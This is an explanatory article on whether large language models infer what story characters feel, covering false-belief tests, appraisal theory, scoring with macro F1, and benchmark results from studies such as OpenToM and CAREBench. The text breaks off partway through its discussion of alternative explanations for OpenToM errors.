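# Do large language models understand what characters in stories feel?

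## How readers work out what a character feels, and how models are tested on it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can summarise a story, answer questions about it and comment on its characters. Over the past few years, researchers have used short stories to measure how well these models work out what characters know, want and feel, and to compare their answers with those of human readers. Stories suit this purpose because they leave much of what a character feels unstated. Readers infer it from what happened, what the character saw and hoped for, and how people usually react.

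Saying that a model "understands" a character's feelings can mean several things. In the modest sense, which a test can settle, it means that the model reliably infers the right feeling. The model gives the same answer when someone renames the characters or moves the scene, but changes it when a detail that matters changes. The model does not have to feel anything itself. Research on models' internal representations may support a stronger sense of the word, but scores on stories cannot do so alone.

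### The Sally-Anne test

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, believe, want, intend or feel. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), lists seven kinds of mental state that this ability covers: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and non-literal communication such as sarcasm. Researchers have studied beliefs the most.

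Many tests of belief descend from the Sally-Anne test, which the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it and still believes it is where she left it. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children got this right. Children under four mostly point to the box, where the marble really is.

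The researcher also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start. A child who gets these wrong has not followed the story, so a wrong answer about Sally is then weak evidence about theory of mind. Leslie (2000) points out that predicting where Sally will search requires knowing both where she believes the marble is and that she wants it. If she did not want the marble, she would not look for it. Her desire is easy to overlook because it is so obvious here, but for questions about feelings it matters at least as much as her belief.

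"Where will Sally look?" is a *first-order* question, because it concerns what one character thinks or feels. A *second-order* question concerns what one character thinks another thinks or feels, as in "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" Psychologists often test second-order reasoning with a story about an ice cream van. Mary and John hear from the ice cream man that he will be in the park all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then tells John that he is moving to the church, and on his way there he meets Mary and tells her too. John does not know that Mary has been told, so he will expect her to go to the park. The same distinction applies to feelings. Sally's disappointment at finding the basket empty is first-order, and Anne's expectation that Sally will be disappointed is second-order.

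A false belief changes what a character feels as well as what she does. *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind*, a study of how young children follow stories, uses Little Red Riding Hood as its example. The grandmother lets the wolf in because she thinks it is her granddaughter, and the girl later walks into the house without realising that the wolf is there. The girl is not afraid at that moment, although the reader is afraid for her. Children seem to find the effect of a false belief on emotion harder to understand than the belief itself. *The link between emotion comprehension and cognitive perspective taking* (Macheta, Gut and Pons, 2023) reviews earlier work and reports that children grasp ignorance and false belief at five to six years, and the effect of these on emotions at six to seven. These ages vary with the task and the country (Western children typically pass false-belief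 tests at around four).

### From an event to a feeling

In these tests, an *emotion* is what a character feels at a given point in a story, such as fear or relief. An *attitude* is a coarser category, a character's positive, neutral or negative stance towards another character's action. Once Sally finds out who took the marble, her attitude to what Anne did is probably negative, whether she is angry, hurt or both. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may test either. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests attitudes. A correct answer about an attitude is weaker evidence that a model understands what a character feels than a correct answer about an emotion, because "negative" fits anger, fear and grief alike.

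Sometimes the text names the feeling. If a sentence says that Sally was furious, finding the word "furious" is enough. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, separate two kinds of inference. Emotion recognition starts from an expression, such as a smile or a tone of voice, and is written P(e | x), the probability of emotion e given expression x. The other kind starts from the situation and is written P(e | o, b, d), the probability of the emotion given the outcome o of an event and the person's beliefs b and desires d. In many passages of fiction, both kinds of inference give the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which one a reader or a model used.

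The emotion a character shows can differ from the one the character feels. In a story that psychologists tell to children, Pablo wants a racing car for his birthday. His grandmother gives him a fluffy toy, and he smiles and thanks her. *Children's Individual Differences in Executive Function and Theory of Mind* uses the story to test whether children can tell real from apparent emotion. It counts sadness as the correct answer, so anyone who goes by the smile and says that Pablo is happy gets it wrong.

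Working out a feeling from the situation takes three steps. First, the reader needs to know what happened, including where people and things ended up. Keeping track of these locations, or of where a character believes things are, is called *physical-state tracking*. Second, the reader narrows the facts to the character's *accessible information*, which is what the character has seen, heard or learned from someone else. Third, the reader judges how a person with this character's wants would feel if they knew only that. This judgement draws on *social commonsense*, everyday knowledge of norms and typical reactions, such as that people dislike it when others take their things.

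An office example from Ong and colleagues shows how the steps can fail separately. Bob learns that a colleague has just received glowing performance reviews. He knows that she wants a promotion, so he expects her to be pleased. If he also knows that she did not expect the reviews, he will predict surprise as well. But if he wrongly thinks she knew about them beforehand, he will leave out the surprise. His mistake is about the information accessible to her, not about how people react. A language model that gives the wrong emotion may have made the same kind of mistake, misread the event, or lacked the social commonsense, and the wrong answer alone does not show which.

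### Appraisal

Appraisal theorists in psychology hold that an emotion arises from a person's *appraisal* of an event, which is their evaluation of it against their goals, expectations and sense of who caused it. Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, list the variables that most versions of the theory share: whether the event matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, how certain the person is, who or what caused the event, and how much control the person has over it. They give the example of a woman who cannot sleep because of her neighbour. She is not getting what she wants, she sees the neighbour as the cause, and she does not know whether she can change the situation. If a storm were keeping her awake, she would have nobody to be angry with. In the psychologist Richard Lazarus's version of the theory, fear goes with an event that matters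 to a person's goals, works against them and is hard to cope with.

One event can produce different emotions in different people. Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, report what more than 3,000 working adults in several countries said they would feel if they overheard two friends saying unpleasant things about them at a party. Anger was the most common answer, at 42.8%, then sadness at 38.3% and contempt at 23.8%, while 14.2% chose good humour. Many people chose more than one emotion. On an appraisal account, the answers vary because people care about different things. Someone who wants above all to keep the friendship is likely to be sad, someone who demands loyalty is likely to be angry, and someone who never cared much about these friends can laugh it off. If readers of a test story learn only that a character overheard the remarks, "What does she feel?" has several defensible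 answers. One answer stands out only if they also learn something about her goals.

Readers seem to evaluate events in the same way on other people's behalf, which Ong and colleagues call third-person appraisal. In their gambling experiments, they varied the payoffs and the odds and asked participants how a gambler would feel afterwards. The answers depended both on the amount won and on how it compared with what the gamble would pay on average, so the same winnings could please one gambler and disappoint another. Participants expected gamblers to react more strongly to falling short of the average than to beating it, and to feel worse after coming close to a bigger prize.

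*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model (not a language model) of how observers predict the emotions of people in a public, high-stakes dilemma. The model infers a person's beliefs and preferences, compares the outcome with what the person expected and wanted, and uses the result to predict 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy. Preferences about money were not enough to explain observers' predictions, so the full model also includes a preference for equity and a wish to keep a good reputation.

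### Test formats and scores

Most tests give the model a story and a question as text. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of a few options, so marking is easy and does not depend on the marker's opinion. However, Chen and colleagues note that the score is based only on the final option, so it cannot show whether the model followed the story or reached the answer some other way.

Free answers show more, but someone has to mark them, and researchers may use another language model when there are thousands, too many to read by hand. The benchmark ToMChallenges used OpenAI's GPT-4. Chen and colleagues warn that how well a model marks may depend on its own theory of mind. For example, a model that takes every smile for happiness would accept the wrong answer about Pablo.

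A third format is the rating. The children who heard Pablo's story pointed to one of seven drawn faces: three sad, one neutral and three happy. Those who had answered correctly so far then explained why he smiled. Ratings can record how strong a feeling is. With a separate scale for each emotion, they can also record mixed feelings, which a single choice among options cannot.

Whatever the format, researchers often put the same questions to people, whose score is the *human baseline*. They may also score models more strictly. In ToMi, a 2019 benchmark of Sally-Anne-style stories, one measure counts a story as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. FANToM, another benchmark, calls a model's theory of mind "illusory" when the model gets some questions right but fails others that need the same reasoning. Both checks help test whether a model understands a story in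 the modest sense above, because a lucky guess or a useful phrase in the text rarely helps with every question.

When the answers are categories, the choice of score also matters. Suppose a test of attitudes has 20 questions, and the correct answer is "negative" for 12 of them, "neutral" for 5 and "positive" for 3. A model that always answers "negative" gets 60% right without reading the stories.

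*Macro F1*, a score from 0 to 1, guards against this. For each answer class one first computes precision (of the times the model gave this answer, the share that were right) and recall (of the questions where this answer was correct, the share the model got). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so the 3 positive questions count as much as the 12 negative ones. For the model that always answers "negative", precision on that class is 12/20 = 0.60 and recall is 12/12 = 1, which gives an F1 of 0.75. The other two classes score 0 because the model never chooses them. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.75 / 3 = 0.25.

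Now take a second model that also gets 12 of the 20 right, but spreads its answers:

| Class | Questions | Times the model gave this answer | Of those, right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 12 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Positive | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Its macro F1 is 0.57, more than twice as high, although the number of correct answers is the same. With three classes, a model that always gives the same answer cannot score above one third. Random guessing would get only about a third of these 20 questions right but would score roughly 0.31, higher than the constant answer. The attitude questions in OpenToM show the same pattern, with 0.328 for random guessing and 0.174 for always giving the most common answer. A macro F1 should therefore not be compared directly with a percentage of correct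 answers.

### What is in dispute

Chen and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether language models have theory of mind, in which some studies report promising signs and others find the ability superficial and unstable. There are three main views on how well models understand characters' feelings. One is that models now do about as well as people. Another is that many of their correct answers come from *misleading cues*, features of the text that often go with an answer but do not determine it, like Pablo's smile. These two views can be tested by editing a story so that the cue suggests a different feeling from the character's situation, because only a model that relies on the situation should still get the feeling right. The third view is that models lack the long acquaintance with characters' history and habits that someone who has read a whole novel brings to each scene. That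 could be true even of a model with perfect scores on 200-word stories.

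## The view that models read characters' feelings about as well as people do

Several groups of psychologists and computer scientists have concluded that language models are about as good as people at working out what a character in a short story feels, and better on some tests. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post by the researchers behind one of these studies, separates affective empathy (feeling what another person feels) from cognitive empathy (understanding what the person feels). The researchers think affective empathy may remain out of reach for current systems, but cognitive empathy is well within reach. The view does not imply that models are good at comforting people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that those that excelled at perceiving emotions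 often failed to stay empathetic over a conversation.

Some of the early evidence came from the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, in which people read short scenes and write down how those involved would feel. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports a total score of 97 for both ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, while French men average about 56 and French women about 59. But the scale gives more credit for specific and mixed emotion words, so fluent writers have an advantage that they wouldn't have on a multiple-choice test.

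### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies.

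Only two of the five tests are about what someone feels. The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding has 42 items of two or three sentences. In one of them, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses between joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The models averaged 78% on this test, and 200 Australian undergraduates had averaged 60%. The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test has 20 longer stories, and the test-taker picks the pair of emotions that fits best. The models averaged 85%, against 67% for 180 online workers. The other three tests are about what to do with a feeling, such as how to calm a colleague who has just lost his job. The models led by 26 to 30 points on those. Their lead on the two tests relevant to reading characters is therefore about 18 points, which is smaller than in the headline figures but still large.

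The Geneva stories also make part of the task easier because they describe bodily reactions and urges as well as events. For example, Rachel feels like dancing at a concert, and her heart speeds up when the singer appears. These signs can help a test-taker recognise the emotion without working it out from what Rachel wanted and what happened. The Australian test has fewer such signs, so it is better evidence.

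"Better than people" here means that the models agreed with the answer key more often than the average test-taker did. On the Australian test, the models' average score was about 1.4 standard deviations above the students' average, which would put it ahead of most students but not all. The test's designers took the key from appraisal theory, and a different key would give different scores. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people reviewed some of a model's "wrong" answers on this test and found several reasonable.

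A more serious worry is that the models may have been trained on the tests. The Australian test dates from 2008, and its full item list is available online. A model trained on the questions and answers could score well without working anything out. This problem, called contamination, affects any short published test, and a high score cannot rule it out. The Geneva test of emotion regulation provides weak evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. Its items are under copyright, but the models scored 86% on it, their highest average on any of the five tests. The evidence is weak because copyrighted text can also end up in training data.

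Schlegel and her co-authors also tested whether a model could do more than repeat the old answers. They had ChatGPT-4 write new items, with answers, for all five tests, which yielded 105 new scenarios. To check that these were not paraphrases, they asked 434 people to rate how similar each one was to the original scenarios on a seven-point scale. For 88% of the new scenarios, no original reached a rating of 5. Another 467 people took an original test and its new counterpart. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other (an average correlation of 0.46). The researchers believe that being able to both solve and write such tests reflects a high level of conceptual understanding.

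The averages were nearly identical, but the results differed widely between tests. People scored 68% on the original Geneva emotion knowledge test and 47% on ChatGPT-4's version, while on a test of managing emotions they scored 69% on the original and 93% on the new version. The new version of the Australian understanding test was as hard as the original, but people's answers to its different items were only weakly related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far those answers go together, was 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the original. The exercise shows that ChatGPT-4 could write plausible new scenarios. Because the other models did not take the new tests, it does not show how well the six models would have scored on questions they could not have seen.

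Schlegel and colleagues also compared which items were hard for people and for models. Across 105 items, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers from the models. They suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text similarly. But a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some items might be easier for both because the wrong options are implausible.

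### Changing one cause at a time

A stronger test uses new stories and changes each cause of a character's feeling separately. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. In its running example, Amy, a high-school student, has applied to a state college and a private one. She wants one of the two, and she believes either that she can influence the admissions decision or that it is mostly random. Then one college accepts her and the other rejects her.

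Suppose that the state college accepts her. If that is the one she wanted, she should appraise the event as helping her goal, and if she also thinks she had some control over it, the theory predicts joy. The same letters mean something else to an Amy who wanted the private college. The four possibilities are:

| Amy wanted | Amy thinks admissions are | Her appraisal | Predicted emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
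| State college | Partly in her control | Helps her goal, some control | Joyful |
| State college | Mostly random | Helps her goal, little control | Grateful |
| Private college | Partly in her control | Goes against her goal, some control | Frustrated |
| Private college | Mostly random | Goes against her goal, little control | Disappointed |

If the private college accepts her instead, joy and gratitude move to the bottom two rows, which makes eight stories. Each contains both an acceptance and a rejection, so a model can't identify the feeling from either word alone. By the theory's predictions, a model that always linked a rejection with disappointment would be right in two of the eight stories, no better than guessing. A model that used every detail except what Amy wanted could be right in at most four.

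This is why varying the causes separately is better evidence than a single accuracy score. In an ordinary set of stories, the event alone is often enough to predict the feeling (most people who lose their job are upset), so a model could score well without taking anyone's goals into account. In Amy's story, the model has to change its answer when only her goal changes. It also has to make inferences in other directions, such as working out which college Amy wanted, given that the state college accepted her, she thought she could influence the decision and she is joyful. A learned link from events to feelings is not enough to answer that.

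Gandhi and colleagues used 20 background stories, each with eight versions and four kinds of question, which gives 32 items per story. Ten stories varied goals and control, as Amy's does, and ten varied whether the outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. They presented every item once as text alone and once with a picture of the character's face, making 1,280 items in all. The items were answered by 567 people, about 20 per item.

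The researchers took the majority's choice as the correct answer, not the theory's prediction. They had good reason to. In the stories about safety and expectation, the emotion that the theory predicted agreed with participants' answers only 41% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 69% of the time. The human baseline is how often a participant chose the same answer as the majority of the others. These are the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the text-only items:

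| What had to be inferred | Typical participant | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (goal and control stories) | 64% | 62% | 25% |
| Outcome (goal and control stories) | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Outcome (safety and expectation stories) | 76% | 89% | 50% |
| The character's goal | 86% | 88% | 50% |
| The character's sense of control | 73% | 87% | 50% |
| Whether the outcome was safe | 70% | 61% | 50% |

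The score for goals comes from runs in which the prompt told Claude to reason step by step. Without that instruction, Claude scored 69%. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same test and conclude that all three models generally match the agreement between people and sometimes exceed it. However, Claude was well below people, and not far above guessing, at inferring whether an outcome was safe for the character, a weakness that an overall average would have hidden.

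A model can score above the typical participant by predicting the most common answer. Suppose that 13 of 20 people say Amy is disappointed and 7 say she is frustrated. The human baseline for this question is 65%, the share of people who agree with the majority. A model that answers "disappointed" scores 100%, but it has not understood Amy better than the 7 people who said "frustrated". This scoring also makes Claude's 62% on emotions less impressive than it looks, because a model that always predicted the majority answer would have scored 100%, well above the human baseline.

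Contamination is much less of a concern for this test than for the published ones, because the researchers generated the items for the study. They used a language model to fill in the details of each story, but it supplied only goals, beliefs and outcomes, which the researchers then combined, and it never had to predict how anyone would feel. The themes are still familiar, and a model could have learned how applicants usually feel from the many stories about college applications in any large collection of text. But people learn it that way too, and the eight versions of Amy's story require more than knowing the usual reaction.

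Another objection is that the stories are short and state every relevant fact. Amy's story includes what she wants and how much control she thinks she has. It supplies the first two of the three steps from an event to a feeling (what happened and what the character knows of it) and tests only the last. Schlegel and her co-authors concede a similar limitation in their own tests, which have a clear structure, whereas real emotional situations are often ambiguous and can involve conflicting information. Defenders of the view can reply that isolating the last step is deliberate, since a wrong answer then cannot come from losing track of the plot. That seems right, but it also limits the conclusion. The results are good evidence that models can infer a feeling from a stated goal and outcome, but they provide little evidence about whether models can do so when the goal emerges over forty pages.

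### Agreement with the average reader

Other short stories leave the appraisal to the reader. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used 200 of them, each about 50 words long. The neuroscientists Amy Skerry and Rebecca Saxe had written them for a study of how the brain represents other people's emotions. None mentions the character's reaction. In one, a student has worked hard for a quiz but does not know half the answers because her section leader forgot to assign the readings, and he then refuses to raise her grade. The reader has to judge whether this is unfair and whether he is to blame.

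GPT-4 rated each story on the same scales people had used. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 for happiness, 0.94 for sadness, 0.93 for fear and 0.89 for anger. The correlations were about as high for most of the appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was for the character (0.95) and whether she had caused it (0.89). Surprise was the exception among the emotions, at 0.67.

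"Matching people" means something different here than in Amy's case. A correlation of 0.97 means that GPT-4 almost always gave higher happiness ratings to the stories that people, on average, rated as happier. The ratings themselves could still differ, since a model that rated every story two points higher than people did could reach a correlation of 1. GPT-4 did give these stories much higher surprise ratings than people did. The correlation also compares GPT-4 with an average of many people's ratings, which cancels out individual disagreements. Skerry and Saxe published the stories in 2015, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data.

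GPT-4 seems to have been closer to the average than any one person is. Skerry and Saxe had written the stories to evoke 20 different emotions. When Tak and Gratch trained a classifier to recover the intended emotion from ten appraisal ratings, it was right 46% of the time with people's ratings and 95% of the time with GPT-4's. This is partly because GPT-4 is in effect a single rater with a little random variation, while the human ratings came from many people. But the gap also suggests that GPT-4 treats emotions as more distinct from one another than people do.

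The latest version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares 72 people with eight models, including the 2026 models GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. People and models rated everyday situations on 17 appraisals as if they were in them, with the emotion named for each situation. They agreed on the broad pattern of which appraisals go with which emotions. However, the models' ratings varied less than people's between situations with the same emotion, and differed more between emotions. The models' ratings were also more alike than those of different groups of people. Telling the models to answer as people from particular backgrounds did not make the structure of their ratings more human.

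The variation that the models miss partly reflects consistent differences in how people see events. In the same study, how individuals differed from the average in one half of their situations correlated at 0.66 with how they differed in the other half. A model that always gives the average reaction will be predictably wrong about people who consistently see events differently, and presumably about characters like them.

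Gandhi and colleagues partly answer this. They sampled 20 answers per question from each model, with more randomness than in the main test, and compared the spread with that among people. The models came closer to the human spread than an even split between the options would have, but this is a weak test because people rarely split evenly.

Tak and Gratch offer a different defence. In their second study, GPT-4's interpretations were closer to the judgements of outside readers than to the reports of the people who had lived through the events. That would be a problem for a therapist, who needs to know how a particular patient feels, but Tak and Gratch argue that a storytelling system should follow how people in general would see the situation. This fits fiction rather well, because a character cannot be asked how they feel. The defence works best when the story says little about who the character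 is. If the author has spent several chapters establishing that a woman takes insults as a joke, the average reaction to an insult is the wrong answer for her. The 200 stories in this test were far too short to include such a case.

### Models from 2026 and people on the same stories

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models without using old published items or averaged answers. It contains 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, each about 95 words long. The narrators reported how they had appraised the events and which emotions they had felt, often several at once. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers each read the text and answered the same questions on the narrator's behalf, as did GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four smaller models. The narrator's own report counted as the correct answer, so "matching people" here means guessing a stranger's feelings from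 a short account as well as another person can.

| Measure | Human readers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.365 | 0.357 |
| Negative emotions, F1 averaged over stories | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| Positive emotions, F1 averaged over stories | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.490 |
| Positive emotions, macro F1 | 0.470 | 0.475 | 0.499 |

Both models were better than human readers at rating appraisals and identifying negative emotions. For positive emotions, the result depends on how F1 is averaged. People did clearly better when the researchers computed F1 for each story and then averaged, but both models matched or slightly outperformed people on macro F1, which weights all emotions equally. The models often failed to detect that a narrator was hopeful, grateful or inspired.

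The readers and models also explained in writing how they thought the narrator had seen the event. The results were mixed, although Sun and colleagues conclude that models fall short of people here. On a sample of 100 accounts, human judges found about 57% of the explanations from GPT-5.2 and Claude consistent with the narrator's own, compared with 45% of those from human readers. When the judges had to pick the best explanation, they chose the human one slightly more often than Claude's and somewhat more often than GPT-5.2's. The researchers suggest that people write briefly and draw on their own experience, which works well when the situation is clear, while models write at length and so are more likely to get at least part of the explanation right.

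These results are probably the strongest evidence available for the view. The accounts were new, the events were real, and the models had to predict what a particular person reported, not what most readers would say. Two features of the design may have favoured the models. A chatbot based on GPT-4o guided the narrators through a series of questions and then assembled the text, mostly in their own words, so the accounts may be more complete and orderly than those people usually give. Each human score is also the average for individual readers, not the score for the pooled judgement of all five.

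The researchers also tested whether models could reproduce the disagreements between the five readers. They report results only for the four smaller models, which were close to chance at predicting which appraisals readers would disagree about. Adding a description of each reader's background and personality helped little.

In *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, react to changes in a story as people do. They note that GPT-4 had already reached human level on tests of irony and hints, and fell short only on recognising faux pas. They wrote 24 everyday scenes of one person helping another, without using language models, and varied each in the manner of Gandhi's group. In one scene, it starts to pour after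 class, and a student with an umbrella shares it with a deskmate who has none. The deskmate has to hurry back to the dormitory in the pressing version, and was not planning to leave yet in the unneeded version. Half of the 48 human participants, all students in Shanghai, read the scenes as the person receiving help and half as the helper. Both groups rated how grateful the recipient felt on a five-point scale.

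In this study, a model matches people if a change in the story shifts its ratings by the same amount as people's. People rated gratitude 1.33 points higher when the recipient's need was pressing than when there was no need. The models also took need into account, if anything too much. Their ratings rose by between 1.16 and 1.83 points, and 11 of the 12 models had a larger increase than people did.

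Changing whose side the story is told from gave a different result. People who imagined receiving the help rated their own gratitude at 4.16, while those who imagined giving it rated the recipient's gratitude at 3.41. The models' ratings differed between the two sides by 0.05 to 0.73 points, and for 11 of the 12 models the gap was clearly smaller than the human gap of 0.76. The exception was Doubao-2.1-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, though it too fell short of people when rating how difficult the help had been to give.

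A model that gives the same answer from both the helper's and the recipient's perspective may still be right about the recipient, but it misses that helpers in the human data underestimate how much their help meant. A reader who follows a scene through one character's eyes needs to know what that character is likely to misjudge as well as the facts. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and models that think for longer before answering might do better. Telling the models that they were Chinese university students who should answer from their own impressions widened the gap between the two perspectives by an average of 0.10 points, but it had been 0.44 points smaller than the human gap.

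## The view that models guess feelings from cues the character cannot see

A narrator often tells the reader things that a character does not know, such as what another character secretly intends. To work out how the first character feels, the reader has to ignore those things. On this view, language models often fail to do so. They pick out a striking detail anywhere in the text, such as a kind motive or a selfish streak, and give the feeling that usually goes with it, even if the character could not know about it. Many of their answers would still be right, because kind motives usually lead to welcome actions. Testing this view therefore requires stories in which a kind motive leads to an unwelcome action, or a selfish motive leads to a welcome one.

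An early version of this criticism concerned beliefs. In a standard test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test, but in many of Ullman's examples it failed to recognise that seeing the popcorn changed her belief. It seems to have based its answer on the label or the familiar outline of the test. The OpenToM benchmark applies the same idea to feelings.

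### How OpenToM separates the action from the motive

Xu and colleagues built OpenToM in late 2023. It contains 696 stories, including 100 longer versions. Each story has two main characters. The mover takes an object somewhere else, and the observer may or may not see it happen.

The researchers thought that characters in older tests such as Sally-Anne lacked personalities and reasons for what they did, so they began by giving their characters both. A program gives the mover one of three personalities. A considerate mover acts for the observer's comfort, an inconsiderate one acts for their own comfort, and a "negativistic" one acts to make the observer uncomfortable. The program also randomly decides whether the observer likes or hates the object, and what the mover believes, perhaps falsely, about this preference.

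GPT-3.5-Turbo then suggests three things the mover might do and why, and picks the one that best suits the mover's personality (for a considerate mover, the most considerate). This produces a three-paragraph plot, which always says whether the observer saw the move. The model turns the plot into a story, with instructions to leave out the observer's attitude and stop right after the main event. People then checked the stories for phrases that gave answers away and revised 17.8% of the drafts.

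In the researchers' main example, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy (not the college applicant from the previous section) thinks he hates them. They both notice a rubber duck in a bucket. Amy is considerate and wants to keep the duck away from Sam, so she puts it in her backpack. She does not know that Sam is watching. What is Sam's attitude towards what she did?

The expected answer is "negative". The reader knows that Amy means well, but Sam only sees her take away something he loves. The causal diagram behind the question can be written in one line:

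mover's personality and preferences → mover's intention → action → observer's attitude ← observer's own preference

The mover's intention may also depend on the observer's preference. The observer can see only the action and knows only his own preference, so the correct answer is the attitude that maximises

P(attitude | do(action), observer's preference)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means treating the action as if someone had set it from outside, which cuts the link to whatever caused it. Sam's attitude then depends on the duck going into the backpack and on his love of ducks, but not on Amy's reasons. A model might instead take a shortcut and estimate P(attitude | intention) or P(attitude | personality), both of which would suggest "positive" in Sam's case.

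The mover's false beliefs are there to make these shortcuts fail. Here are four variations on the duck story that follow the benchmark's rules:

| Mover | Observer's view of the duck | Mover thinks the observer | Mover's action | Expected attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | Loves it | Loves it | Puts it within reach | Positive |
| Considerate | Loves it | Hates it | Takes it away | Negative |
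| Negativistic | Loves it | Loves it | Gets rid of it | Negative |
| Negativistic | Hates it | Loves it | Gets rid of it | Positive |

A model that relied only on personality would be right in the first and third rows and wrong in the other two. In the last row, a spiteful mover pleases the observer by mistake.

The full question is what Sam's attitude would be "assuming he observed it", so the model has to suppose that the observer saw the move even in stories where he had already left. The attitude questions therefore test whether a model can ignore what is going on in the mover's mind, not whether it can tell who was in the room.

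### What the models of 2023 got wrong

Xu and colleagues tested six models in December 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4-Turbo did best on attitudes, with a macro F1 of 0.544. The human score was 0.862, which measures how far three annotators agreed. Mistral's open model Mixtral scored 0.476, GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.410, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 between 0.240 and 0.415. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step raised its attitude score by only 0.036, but helped far more with questions about whether a character thinks the object has moved.

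The errors were lopsided, as the recall for each attitude shows:

| Correct attitude | Mixtral | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.952 |
| Positive | 0.206 | 0.220 | 0.264 |
| Neutral | 0.194 | 0.278 | 0.194 |

GPT-4-Turbo recognised nearly every negative attitude but only about a quarter of the positive ones and a fifth of the neutral ones (recalls of 0.952, 0.264 and 0.194). These figures show the direction of the errors more reliably than their exact size, because they do not quite fit the overall macro F1 of 0.544. Always giving the most common answer scores only 0.174, which implies that this answer is right for about 35% of the questions and that the three attitudes are about equally common. In that case, the recalls cannot produce a macro F1 much above 0.48. The recalls and the overall score probably come from different sets of answers.

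Xu and colleagues then looked at the mover's personality in the stories the models got wrong. They counted an error as matching when the wrong answer had the same tone as the personality, for example "negative" with an inconsiderate or negativistic mover. With the plain prompt, the shares were:

| Error | Mixtral | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude called negative | 100% | 93% | 100% |
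| Neutral attitude called negative | 76% | 84% | 80% |
| Neutral attitude called positive | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that the models wrongly link the mover's personality to the observer's attitude. Every time GPT-4-Turbo mistook a pleased observer for a displeased one, the mover was an unpleasant person. We would expect this error from a model that infers from "Andrew was a negativistic person" that whatever Andrew does will be unwelcome.

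Some of these percentages are less striking than they look. Two of the three personalities are unkind, so if the program used all three equally often and the models ignored them, about 67% of the wrong "negative" answers would match anyway. The 80% for neutral attitudes is not far above that. The 100% for positive attitudes and the result in the last row are much harder to attribute to chance, since only about a third of the errors in the last row would match by accident. But the last row may be based on very few cases, because the models seldom answered "positive".

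### Other explanations for the errors

The models most likely both leaned towards "negative" and tended to answer according to the mover's character. Every story is about someone moving an object, often without asking, and people generally dislike that. A model that applied this generalisation too widely would find nearly all the negative attitudes and miss most of the others, which is roughly what happened. But a negative lean alone would also produce errors in stories with considerate movers. It does not explain why every positive attitude that GPT-4-Turbo called negative came from a story with an unkind mover, or why the wrong "positive" answers all came from stories with considerate ones.

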